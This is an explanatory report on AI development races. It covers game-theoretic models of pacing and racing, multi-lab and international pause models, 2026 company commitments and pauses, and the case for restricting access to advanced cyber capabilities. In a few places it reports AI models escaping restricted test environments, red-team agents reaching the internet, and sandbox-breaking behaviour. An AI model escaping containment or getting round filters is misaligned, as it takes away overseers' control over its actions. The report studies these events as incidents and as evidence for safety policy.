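Suppose u is 0.6 a year, v is 0.4 and g is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The outcome depends on the hazard:

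| Hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(u − v) | Below 10% a year | Racing; permanent pacing breaks down |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 30% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)u | Above 30% a year | Pacing; permanent racing breaks down |

If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the table refers to the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

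The cutoffs depend on how much profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up (1 − g)(u − v), or 10% a year. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)u, or 30% a year, because its rival's progress reduces its profit growth as much as before. It therefore takes a smaller hazard to make both firms slow down together than to make one slow down alone.

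With a constant hazard of 20% a year, pacing is worth 5 times a firm's current annual profit, and racing is worth only 3.3 times. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too. Either outcome can therefore persist. The firms can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once either departs from the plan.

Pacing also becomes less attractive if safety is already far behind. In the same example, two equally advanced firms would rather race if they are more than about 0.8 years of full-speed progress above the threshold, because they would have to pause for over 1.6 years before safety caught up and would be exposed to the hazard throughout. If Lifland is right that safety research needs many years, profit alone may not persuade developers to wait for it.

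### How faster safety research changes the race

When safety research progresses faster, firms can move faster while staying on the threshold, so they give up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 10% and 30% to 4% and 12%. A hazard of 20% a year is then high enough to rule out permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress never shrinks the range of hazards at which firms can pace, and never widens the range at which they can race.

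Faster safety research doesn't always eliminate the race, however. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. When safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, a racing firm pulls ahead of it very slowly, so racing stays fairly safe for a long time. With g at 0.5, racing remains stable if each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds less than about 35 percentage points to the annual hazard. As g approaches 1, that limit falls to 6 points, but no further. If the hazard is instead constant above the threshold, both cutoffs fall to zero as g approaches 1, and permanent racing becomes unstable.

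The model leaves out spillover, but a small extension can include it. The cutoffs depend on the difference between the firms' top speed and the speed of safety research, g. Suppose new safety research raises g from 0.5 to 0.6, but spills over enough to raise the firms' top speed from 1 to 1.2. The difference grows from 0.5 to 0.6, and the cutoffs rise to 12% and 36%, so pacing is harder to sustain even though safety research is a fifth faster.

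Spillover from capabilities research to safety research also makes pacing less attractive. Suppose the threshold moves at a speed of 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from studying new frontier models, and that this 0.2 shrinks in proportion when the firms slow down. Firms that stay on the threshold can then move at only 0.375, and the lower cutoff rises from 10% to 12.5%.

The firms in this model care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of hazard.

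### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

In the analysis so far, each firm knows exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, developers often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider firms that deploy new capabilities after a fixed delay. Until deployment, those capabilities are hidden from the rival and earn nothing. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

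With the example's original numbers and a constant hazard, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough:

| Hazard a year | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 35 months |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

Outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models would shorten the delay. They would help most in the middle rows, because firms race at low hazards and have reason to hold back at high ones regardless of how much they can see.

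*Racing to Ruin* describes a decision that resembles a permanent halt more than pacing. In its model, a firm that stops development can't resume, and there is no safety threshold for it to wait for. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both eventually stop, but rivalry can delay them considerably. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the value of the market grows with a firm's technology, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the frontier advances. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop at a technology level of 1.0, which carries a 22% chance of disaster. If a more advanced firm wins a larger share, the frontier stops between 1.9 and 3.5, with a 44% to 78% chance of disaster. When one firm has the role of stopping first, both stop at the upper end of that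 range.

If one firm stops and its rival learns of it late, the firm that stopped loses ground while the rival keeps going. With long enough delays, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

Faster detection can also backfire when a firm isn't sure that its rival is rational. If trust is very low, both firms race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or never. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

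### Three labs that share a hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster labs race than they would under a common rule, using an assumed scenario. The model has five parts:

1. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls this the takeoff period.
2. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. It spends 5% on safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. With 50% on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving that share lengthens it only to 22.1 months, because research has diminishing returns and a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.
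3. Safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been.
4. The hazard comes partly from having a powerful model in use and partly from training a stronger one. At full speed, the total chance of catastrophe is 75%.
5. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the prize and the value of every lab.

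Suppose three labs race with 50% research shares, and one considers finishing a month later. The extra safety knowledge makes a catastrophe less likely, which raises each lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%. But the lab that waits loses about 0.25% because its reward comes later, and another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win. These losses cancel the gain, so no lab slows down.

If all three labs wait a month together, the safety gain is three times as large, about 8.25%. Their chances of winning the prize don't change, so waiting costs them only 0.25%. A common rule that maximises their total payoff keeps slowing them until another month would bring only 0.25%:

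| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, each equally likely to win whenever it finishes | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
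| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research because delay has very little downside in this model. Labs earn nothing from customers along the way, and no foreign developer can overtake them. The version with a 12-month limit is easier to imagine in practice, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### More labs, published findings and one lab's restraint

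In Gan's model, labs race because they want to win the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. How much each reason matters depends on which one Gan removes first. Competition for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research. The average is 65%.

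Adding labs strengthens both reasons, because each lab then has more rivals to beat and bears a smaller share of the danger it adds. This assumes that total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, extra rivals can lead the labs to choose lower research shares. Even then, total risk rises with the number of labs in all the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

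If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so none could improve its chance of winning by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, and the lab would have to consider the full danger its research added.

Gan's result seems to contradict the earlier advice to limit leakage. In Gooen and Shovelain's model, publishing a capability finding brings AGI closer because other developers keep working at the same rate, whereas in Gan's model they lose their reason to work fast. Gan's result depends on publication being complete and immediate. If a lab can delay publication or keep some research private, developers again have a reason to hurry, and foreign rivals can use whatever the lab has published. A single safety team that publishes a capability finding today doesn't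 create the conditions Gan's model requires, so its leakage is still a drawback.

One lab gains much less for the world by slowing down alone. Gan holds one lab at a lower research share and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If all three had the restrained lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
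| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down somewhat in all three cases, but unilateral restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of the reduction that would result if the same limit bound everyone.

More productive safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe even without a common rule, though the labs cancel part of the benefit by speeding up. If each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%. The labs respond by raising their research shares from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66%. This is partial risk compensation, as in the seat-belt example. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk to 54% in a race, but to 4% under a common rule.

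### How much the numbers depend on judgment

These numbers follow from a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18-month takeoff period and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the importance of a head start at a level that made that choice rational. The model therefore shows how far labs with those incentives would slow down under a common rule, but not that real labs would finish in 18 months.

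Gan cites lower estimates of the risk. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10%, and one group of forecasters puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition for the prize then explains 44% of the gap on average. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, a 50% research share is not stable, however important a head start is.

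The length of the race matters less. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4%. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, Gan can't make a 50% share rational either. In the 9- and 12-month races he calculated, labs put all the computing power they can into capability research if a head start keeps its original value.

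### How long two countries can maintain a pause

A shared rule for American labs still leaves foreign labs free to race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause by two countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because 81% of its progress initially comes from the leader's ideas and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

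If both countries pause research, each has reason to cheat, and the temptation grows because both keep acquiring chips. At the start of the pause, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The visible gap between the countries would stay the same, but the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond.

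Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race. A cheater that gets caught in time ends up in the open race. Monitoring therefore deters cheating if it has about a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating faster, which costs more. Cooperation ends when monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating:

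| Terms of the pause | Last month at which cooperation can continue |
|---|---|
| Original terms | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation can't begin |

Shared safety research extends the pause because it makes cooperation safer, which makes cheating less tempting. This is an unusual case where spreading safety knowledge to a rival directly supports restraint. But the payoffs are invented, and at this level of monitoring an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Rivals also have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation couldn't begin at the original monitoring cost.

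Rules that bind only one country may increase the danger. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk lowers the chance that the leading country, considered alone, causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When a rival is racing too, the same limit raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader mainly when AI is already very capable, so the follower also reaches dangerous levels. This result assumes that all danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period.

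### What companies promised in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down together. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them and an independent board committee, and to use an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race in his model because each lab would gain as much as before by hurrying. Audits could still lower the risk by improving safety work. They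 could also help rivals trust each other, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he proposed mandatory audits, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Limited exceptions would let safety work benefit from the new model before capability research did.

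Amodei's proposal comes close to a common rule, but its effect depends on foreign developers. Gan tests a similar rule, under which capability researchers must use models from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leading country alone from 75% to 68%, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 87% when a foreign rival races without it. Gan doesn't test Amodei's exact proposal, but these results are a reason to seek foreign agreement as well as an American law.

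OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each level. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that OpenAI didn't say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What companies did, and how rivals responded

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work:

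| Pause | Reason | How the company used the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment | Moved resources to safety |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Tested and repaired its defences |
| Anthropic, from November | Higher safety and security standards for the next model | Moved staff to safety and improved security |

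Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the August pause. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped test environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to the company's account quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it then fixed the weaknesses they found.

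So even a short pause can produce useful safety work, at least on problems that engineers can find and repair in days. It gives little evidence about whether a pause would help with slower work, such as the theoretical research Soares worries about. Outside confirmation is also incomplete, because the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they found in an earlier review.

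Anthropic's six-week delay was different because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The company said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security progress by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay may slow capability progress by less than six weeks.

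In Gan's model, if one of three racing labs finishes six weeks later than planned and its rivals don't respond, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 74%, and that lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 31%. If all three finish six weeks later, the risk falls to about 72% and each lab's chance of winning stays the same. Real labs may not yet have reached the takeoff period, so these rough figures are a better guide to the labs' incentives than to how much a delay would reduce the risk.

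Rivals responded to Anthropic's delay mostly with statements. OpenAI published its proposal within hours, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Coverage in the first days of December reported no matching delay by another developer, but it was too soon to judge how rivals would respond, especially since OpenAI had paused training twice before Anthropic's announcement.

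Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which earns money from new AI infrastructure, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the proposed rules and start-ups couldn't. Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

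Companies may also need the government's permission to cooperate. If competitors agree to slow down without it, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

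## Arguments for and against restricting access to advanced capabilities

A developer that won't slow down can still limit what other people get from its work. It can keep back four different things, and arguments about openness often confuse them:

| What the developer withholds | What outsiders can't do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Build on a result | MIRI's unpublished theory, from 2018 |
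| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Run or modify the model on their own computers | OpenAI's GPT-2, for most of 2019 |
| Use of a model | Give it any task at all | Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026 |
| Particular functions | Use it for certain dangerous tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in 2026 |

MIRI (2018) decided to make its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, and couldn't tell in advance what the answers would be useful for.

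MIRI used two analogies to describe how a theory of alignment might affect capabilities research. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds on a result, so an engineer knows how large the error could be, but it doesn't make computers faster. If a theory of alignment resembled that, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the invention of machine learning. A theory of alignment might open up new capabilities research in the same way, perhaps five or ten years later. MIRI added that this risk matters less if AGI is close, because its theory would then have little time to influence anyone.

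The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private.

In an early case of withheld weights, OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but kept back the full one, citing the risk of fake news and spam. By August, two students at Brown University had trained their own copy with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

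Most frontier developers now sell access to their models but keep the weights private. This lets them monitor customers, block requests and withdraw the model later, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

### Who got access in 2026, and on what terms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general sale because it feared large-scale cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), companies including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft could use it for defensive security work, as could roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and in June added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a report that NATO and the European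 Union's cybersecurity agency had received access.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the next version, Mythos 5, over national security risks. Two weeks later it allowed more than 100 trusted American organisations to use the model, as The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported.

By October, security professionals could apply for access themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

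| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test a system, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

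Individuals have to show a government identity document to get access. Organisations that want one of the upper tiers need background checks and controls on their networks, and Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government. Anthropic bans some activities in all three tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and, with limited exceptions, keeps records of what people do with the models.

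Within six months, access to Mythos models had widened from about 50 invited organisations to anyone who could pass an identity check and describe suitable work. Anthropic now mainly withholds certain functions from the general public. Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block tasks such as writing exploits and most biology research. When the filters block a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

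OpenAI has a similar system called Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several models for those approved. For GPT-6 Astra, it works only in organisations also approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Daybreak Red to be switched on for the request, and individuals can't normally apply for that tier. GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, needs a further approval. Customers can't resell any of this access or build it into products for others, though OpenAI has a separate programme for partners.

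### The case for restriction

The argument for withholding something has four premises:

1. Releasing it would speed up careless developers or help people do harm.
2. The restriction will last long enough to matter.
3. People will use the time gained to make AI, or the world it enters, safer.
4. Outside safety research and defence will lose less than everyone gains.

All four have to be true of the particular thing being withheld. For example, they might be true of the ability to write exploits but not of a paper on interpretability.

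### Whether release would do harm

The evidence for misuse is strongest in cybersecurity. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The vulnerabilities included 588 that were previously unknown. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI gave the model its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". The researchers were presumably experts, so the result doesn't show what a beginner could do, but many criminals and intelligence services also employ experts.

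The argument about careless developers is more theoretical. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that openness about science, code and capabilities would probably make the final stage of AI development more competitive. If rivals know nearly everything the leader knows, the leader can't pause for safety without losing. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which, if teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has less room for precautions when its lead is smaller.

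Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that a model is the right place to prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, because the harm depends on what happens outside the conversation. They would put defences where the attack arrives, such as in email filters and browsers. Their argument is convincing for tasks that are nearly always harmless, but less so for writing a working exploit against an unpatched power grid. Restricting the model in that case would block few innocent people, and the victim may have no other defence ready.

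Identity checks partly address the problem of context, since Anthropic can gather more information about an applicant than a single request gives a model. They also create a new risk that a criminal could steal an approved user's account, which is presumably why the upper tiers require company devices and phishing-resistant logins.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a capability achieves little if somebody soon publishes a model that has it. Several estimates exist of how far publicly downloadable models trail the best ones:

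| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models and the frontier | About 3 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Chinese models and the American frontier | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models. The last row is relevant because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights.

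These estimates measure general capability and predate Mythos Preview, so they may be wrong for the hacking ability that developers restricted later in 2026. The true lag could be longer, because most of the data come from a period when anyone could use frontier models and rivals could train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says it is trying to prevent distillation. A rival that can't use Mythos can't distil it, though it may still learn something from Fable.

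However, the average lag makes the second premise look stronger than it is. A restriction on a dangerous capability fails as soon as one developer publishes a model that has the capability but lacks effective safeguards. If the lag ranges from 4 to 14 months, defenders should plan for 4. A jailbreak could also unlock a blocked function well before any rival catches up.

Unpublished research ideas are harder to copy directly than models like GPT-2. The students who copied GPT-2 already knew roughly how OpenAI had built it and that it worked. Without that kind of information to work from, an unusual idea might stay secret for years, though someone else might present an obvious one at the next conference.

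### What people do with the time

Project Glasswing shows that defenders can make use of a head start. By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, started releasing fixes.

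But a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the update. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws at once, and attackers get an equally good tool when the lag ends:

| Lag | Flaws left if defenders repair 500 a month | Flaws left if they repair 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| 7 months | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| 14 months | 3,000 | 0 |

Doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the lag. It may also be easier, since a government or company can pay programmers but can't control every foreign laboratory. Anthropic has done a little of this. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteers secure widely used open-source software.

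The work continues after the first batch because stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, in a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. A Mozilla engineer said that each generation had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's measures of discovery. This suggests that security is improving but that many flaws still need to be fixed.

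The third premise is much weaker when the aim is to align AGI than it is in security, where teams have a list of flaws and know how to fix many of them. MIRI kept its theory private so that researchers could work faster, but announced in 2020 that the programme had largely failed. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure. Still, people who gain time because an idea is withheld may not know how to use it, and a commercial developer can spend the same time on its next model. Anthropic released three further versions of Mythos in the seven months after Mythos Preview.

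In Gooen and Shovelain's model, withholding a capability result helps safety only if safety research continues while capability research slows. If 200 units of capability research remain before AGI and outsiders do 10 a year, withholding a result worth 5 units delays AGI by six months. A safety programme that produces 180 units a year can do 90 more in that time. But if the developer uses the result privately to produce 5 extra units of capability research, AGI comes no later than if it had published the result.

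### What outsiders lose

Restrictions also hinder people with good intentions. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. These refusals were one reason for separate access programmes. OpenAI says that in testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work.

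In early testing, Anthropic's public filters blocked about 55% fewer requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Defenders in the verification programme still face some blocks, and a small firm may struggle to supply the certificates and past test reports that a large one has on file.

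A developer can reduce this loss by giving people the results of a dangerous capability without direct access to it. Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and tracks repairs. Anthropic also allows approved security firms to use its models for clients, provided the clients never prompt the models or see their unedited answers. A hospital, for example, can have its software checked without its staff being able to ask a model for an exploit.

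Outside safety researchers need different kinds of access. Someone who studies flattery can learn a lot by questioning Fable, but someone who studies how a model represents a lie needs its weights. When the weights of frontier models are closed, researchers who need weights have to study older or weaker models, whose failures may differ from those at the frontier. Bostrom thought openness would help outsiders contribute to safety, and that those who did might care more about safety than the average developer.

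Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design test the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such testing is valuable, but three outside groups will think of fewer questions than many more would. The fourth premise is therefore most doubtful for interpretability and other research on a model's internals. A developer could let more vetted researchers examine the weights on its own computers without being able to take them away.

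### Nonproliferation and its critics

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose restricting access to advanced AI much as states already try to keep nuclear material, nerve agents and dangerous pathogens away from terrorists. Governments would track AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their models' weights from theft, and safeguards inside the models would block dangerous requests.

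Chips are the most promising target for restrictions because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and a government can count them, at least in large quantities. Model weights are harder to control because they are files, and a single copy can spread widely.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation fails over time. The first model with a new ability is expensive, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, which hasn't happened with uranium enrichment. If the first model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, matching it after four years would cost about $1.2 million. A government trying to prevent that would have to monitor far more computers and people.

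Toner prefers to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society prepares for a capability that will spread anyway. Project Glasswing takes a similar approach. Its first users find and repair flaws, and the restrictions loosen as others catch up.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation more broadly, because they think it would need ever harsher enforcement and would leave society relying on a few barriers, each of which could fail. They want many independent defences, and they expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because a software company can use AI to search its own code for vulnerabilities before releasing it. They also warn that restrictions reduce competition and give a few companies too much power.

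The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't rely on restriction alone and Toner's buffer exists only while the newest models remain hard to copy. They mainly disagree about what to do when the buffer runs out, which should depend on how fast defenders can adapt. A browser company can send out a repair within days, so a few months of restriction may help a great deal. Developing a vaccine against a new virus, producing it and immunizing people takes much longer. The case for lasting controls is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for most software flaws, even if people eventually get around those controls.

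### When sharing knowledge could stop a race

So far, withholding knowledge has had drawbacks but has at least kept it from rivals. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), describes a race in which the leader does better by giving away some of its knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building bombs.

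In the model, two states do AI research, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery new to both states might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The states don't know how many discoveries it will take. The leader can share discoveries it has already tested, and the laggard can use them without causing new accidents.

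Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The two keep the same relative positions until the leader reaches the breakthrough. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on.

One of Stafford and Trager's examples uses these numbers:

- Research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery.
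- A discovery beyond the current frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough.
- One state's research causes each state an average of 0.25 in accident losses per period.
- A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each if both have it.
- After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.
- Each period's payoff counts for 5% less than the one before.

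Solving the model with these numbers gives the values below. These values leave out the benefit of what the states already know. The leader's values apply just after it makes an ordinary discovery.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's value: bargain or race | Leader's value: share or withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 43.9 or 40.8 | Laggard refuses |
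| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 43.9 or 43.1 | Both accept |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 43.9 or 44.4 | Leader refuses |

Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the leader shares knowledge with a rival that agrees to stop racing. Both sides prefer this bargain only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. A closer rival won't stop because it thinks it can win. If the rival is further behind, it would gladly stop, but the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

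The states don't always reach a bargain. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state that is far enough behind gives up without getting anything in return. If they are worth too much, no bargain works at any distance. Surprisingly, higher stakes can make a bargain more likely. When the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from losing and refuses to share at any distance.

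Paying the laggard money can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries to itself, its lead grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and doesn't agree to the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could also let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works. That would be more like money, since the leader could cut off access once the laggard had fallen behind.

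Some agreements hold without inspections. A laggard that researches in secret still has to pay for the research, can't openly use what it finds, and risks an accident that reveals the work. If the breakthrough is far away, secret research may not be worthwhile. When the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But if the leader shares nothing, the laggard can't tell whether it has no new discovery or is withholding one, so the agreement can collapse even when no one has cheated.

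The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an example of restricting access to an advanced capability. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them, and the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a plain ban, but countries close to being able to build a bomb wanted something in return. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

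This history supports the idea that laggards will trade restraint for knowledge, but it doesn't show that the trade caused the restraint, since many of these countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some of the knowledge needed for a power station is also useful for a bomb, and Stafford and Trager cite research finding that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. They also cite evidence that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

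### What decides between withholding and sharing

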